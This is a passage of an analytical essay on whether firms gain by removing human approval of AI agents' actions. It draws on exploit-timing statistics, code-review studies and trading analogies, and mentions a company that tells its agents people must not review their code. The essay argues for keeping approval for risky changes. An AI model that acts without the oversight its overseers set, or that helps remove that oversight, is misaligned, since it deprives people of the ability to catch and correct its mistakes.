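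These cases show what is possible but not how soon a typical attack comes. The published averages differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The table compares figures from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The 2018 starting figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and the time defenders take comes from Verizon's annual survey, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

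| Source | What it measures | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | average time from patch to attack | 63 days (2018) | 7 days before the patch (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7 | median time from publication of a serious flaw to its entry on the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days (2024) | 5 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | median time from publication of a flaw to first evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
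| Verizon | median time organisations take to patch a flaw fully | 32 days (previous report) | 43 days (2026 report) |

An average can be negative because some attackers know about a flaw long before the software's maker does. VulnCheck's median is much longer than the others because it includes old flaws. Of the 495 flaws that attackers were first found to be using in the first half of 2026, 30% had been public for more than a year.

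A six-minute approval step hardly matters on any of these timescales. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, attackers used 116 on or before the day of publication, when few owners could have patched in time. They first used another 75 between one and 31 days after publication. If those 75 first attacks were evenly spaced, a firm that ran all the affected software and took six minutes longer over every patch would be attacked through one extra flaw about every 48 years. A firm that waited the whole month would be attacked through all 75 in half a year. Attacks probably cluster soon after publication, so the six minutes matter somewhat more than this, but long delays clearly do far more harm.

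Those delays come mostly from work other than approvals. SC Media's commentator lists dependency checks, tests on a copy of the system, backups and a wait for a suitable maintenance period, as well as approvals, so a defender that removed only the approvals would still be slow.

Arriving first also matters less to attackers than it does to traders on an exchange. One group of attackers exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its publication, and five more did so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The first group didn't use up the opportunity, because many machines remained vulnerable.

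The consequences of mistakes differ most between attackers and defenders. If an attacker's exploit crashes somebody else's server, the attacker loses little and can try another. Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part*, a personal blog post, gives this as the reason attackers can freely hand decisions to machines. A hospital that installs a faulty patch, however, may lose its own records system. Attackers therefore have good reason to remove human approval, while defenders have reason to keep it for changes that could break something important.

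A defender can still act quickly without giving an agent unlimited authority. Staff can decide in advance that a program may block access to a vulnerable feature as soon as a credible warning appears, and test the permanent patch afterwards. Exchanges adopted a similar arrangement after the Flash Crash. Blocking access can work, since a web firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks.

Most published flaws never lead to a known attack. Google's researchers had seen attackers use only 0.23% of those published in the first eight months of 2026. They recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate of exploited flaws therefore rose by about two thirds, while the number of new flaws published each month doubled between January and August. These figures end before Google reported exploit_agent, so we can't use them to estimate how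 much harm such systems will do.

AI has also moved the delay to the people who handle reports of new flaws, so finding a flaw a few minutes sooner helps little if they have not dealt with earlier reports. A researcher quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. Some reward programmes have closed because they could not clear the backlog, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. By VulnCheck's count, only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic announced from its own search had become published flaws.

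### When review is the slow step

Ordinary software development shows what happens when agents outpace the people who check them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

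The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer produced 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to review.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the surge in changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less closely, leaving written comments on 39% of changes before the surge and 21% afterwards. They approved about half of all changes without comment throughout the period. Among changes that received a review with written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

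The delay came from changes waiting in a queue for hours or days. Developers could work on something else during that time, so the company lost less output than one might expect from the long queues. Output per developer doubled even though people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. The company may have gained something by skipping review of the rest, but nobody ran an experiment to measure how much.

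It is also unclear what the company lost by reviewing less. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. But bug fixes grew faster than other changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new AI-written code. Their data also omit service failures and code that works now but will be hard to change later.

Some faults are hard to notice even after release. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more. One developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have disrupted how almost everyone viewed their mail. His team realised this only after the change had gone in. On an exchange, the loss from such a mistake would have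 been visible within seconds.

Most developers in the survey who used AI for reviewing said it made their reviews better and faster, but they did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. This suggests that a company cannot count on AI to replace the missing reviewers. It does not show that AI review is useless, because people with the longest queues may be the most likely to turn to AI.

Most of the conditions that made speed valuable in trading are weak in software development. Customers rarely choose a program because one feature arrived an hour sooner, the right change is often debatable, and a mistake can stay hidden for months. But opportunities do recur often, and a single mistake usually does little harm if the developers can undo it. This supports letting agents make small, reversible changes without approval while people review the risky ones, but it doesn't justify abandoning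 review to outpace competitors.

### Would a small lead grow?

The calculations so far have treated each task separately. But some people who expect AI to reward early movers think a small lead this year will produce a larger one next year. That happens only if being ahead helps a firm extend its lead even after rivals have bought the same tools.

In the approval example, the firm that doesn't require approval completes 110 projects in the time its rival completes 100. If the projects only go to customers, it stays 10% ahead. But if each project also makes the firm's agents more productive, the faster firm gains an extra lead in productivity. The table shows this extra lead under two assumptions, with the time per project held fixed.

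| Projects completed by the two firms | Each project adds 1% of current productivity | Each project adds 1% of original productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 110 and 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,100 and 1,000 | 170% | 9% |

The lead keeps growing in the middle column but never exceeds 10% in the last. Whether a small lead compounds therefore depends on whether improvements keep getting larger as the agents improve. A firm's early progress may not show which case applies, since the two leads differ by only five percentage points after a hundred projects.

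In He and colleagues' study, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled by the ninth month. But in the study's statistical model, doubling a developer's accumulated AI-written code raises output by only about 3%, so a firm with 10% more accumulated use than its rival would gain about 0.4%. The researchers chose a formula in which each extra line counts for less than the last, so the data do not prove that returns diminish. Better AI models also came out during those months, and the study could not separate their effect from that of practice. All the developers worked for the same company, so the study cannot show whether a firm that adopts AI early stays ahead of one that adopts it late.

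In trading, three limits kept leads from compounding. The prize in each race could not exceed the value of the stale quote, no signal could travel faster than light, and rivals could buy or build similar links. Only some of these limits apply to AI agents.

- The prize is limited when a client pays a fixed price for a task. A useful discovery or a better AI model can be worth far more than the task that produced it, and no exchange rule caps the amount.
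- The gain from removing approval has a floor, since a firm that has cut six minutes to zero has nothing left to cut. The time and quality of the agent's own work have no known limit as close as the speed of light was to the microwave networks.
- Rivals can buy many of the same agents. The company that He and colleagues studied used Cursor and Claude Code, which are both on general sale. An AI developer can keep its best model to itself for a while, however. Mythos Preview was not on public sale when it produced eight Firefox exploits, and the next best model tested produced two.

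Removing human approval therefore gives a firm a one-off gain, since rivals can do the same in an afternoon. A lasting lead would more plausibly come from a better agent that others cannot buy, especially if its owner uses it to build the next one. A firm with such an agent could still have people approve the agent's actions.

Mistakes can compound too. One developer told Newman and colleagues in an interview that AI systems copy whatever patterns they find in a program, including bad ones. An error that a reviewer misses can then reappear in later changes, and a firm that skipped review to get ahead may spend more and more of its time on repairs.

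### Removing approval out of fear

The calculations assume that firms know how much speed is worth to them. Firms may remove approval even where its benefits outweigh the delay, because they fear losing to a rival without it. This is a serious objection to any reassurance drawn from the calculations.

Suppose approval prevents an average loss of $20 on each $100 task, and the agent waits for it. If clients pay for every task, a firm earns about $91 an hour with approval and $80 without it. If clients pay only the first firm to finish, and the rival has already dropped approval, the firm earns nothing with approval and $40 an hour without it, because it then wins half the contests.

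A manager who doesn't know which kind of market this is would do better on average by dropping approval if the chance of a first-past-the-post market were above 21%. So a manager who thought it nearly four times as likely that clients pay for every task might still remove a check that would probably have made money. If speed did decide everything, the two firms would each earn about $45 an hour if both kept approval and $40 if both dropped it, but neither could safely keep it if the other dropped it.

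Some of the advice companies receive encourages this fear. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) describes a briefing in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, treats AI agents as an operational requirement because teams without them cannot match AI-assisted attackers. The article cites an average time to exploitation of under 20 hours but warns that the figure may be less relevant than it looks. VulnCheck's median of 80 days would alarm a board much less. However, a company can follow the briefing's advice to use agents and still have people approve what the agents do.

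In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of developers said they felt pressure to review code faster more often than they did before AI-assisted programming, and 13% said they felt it less often. Almost half said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee complained that managers assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and don't count the time needed for review. A few companies have gone further. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

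None of this shows that fear is the cause. Reviewers also hurry because they have more to review, and StrongDM may have concluded that its automated tests work better than people. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

Not all trading firms gave in to similar pressure. Baron and colleagues found that only about half of the HFT firms in Sweden reacted at close to the fastest speeds, in a market where being first was profitable. The slower firms could see what they were giving up, because an exchange tells a firm almost immediately that its order arrived too late. A company that loses a client seldom learns whether the winner was faster, cheaper or better, so it could mistakenly believe for years that speed was the reason.
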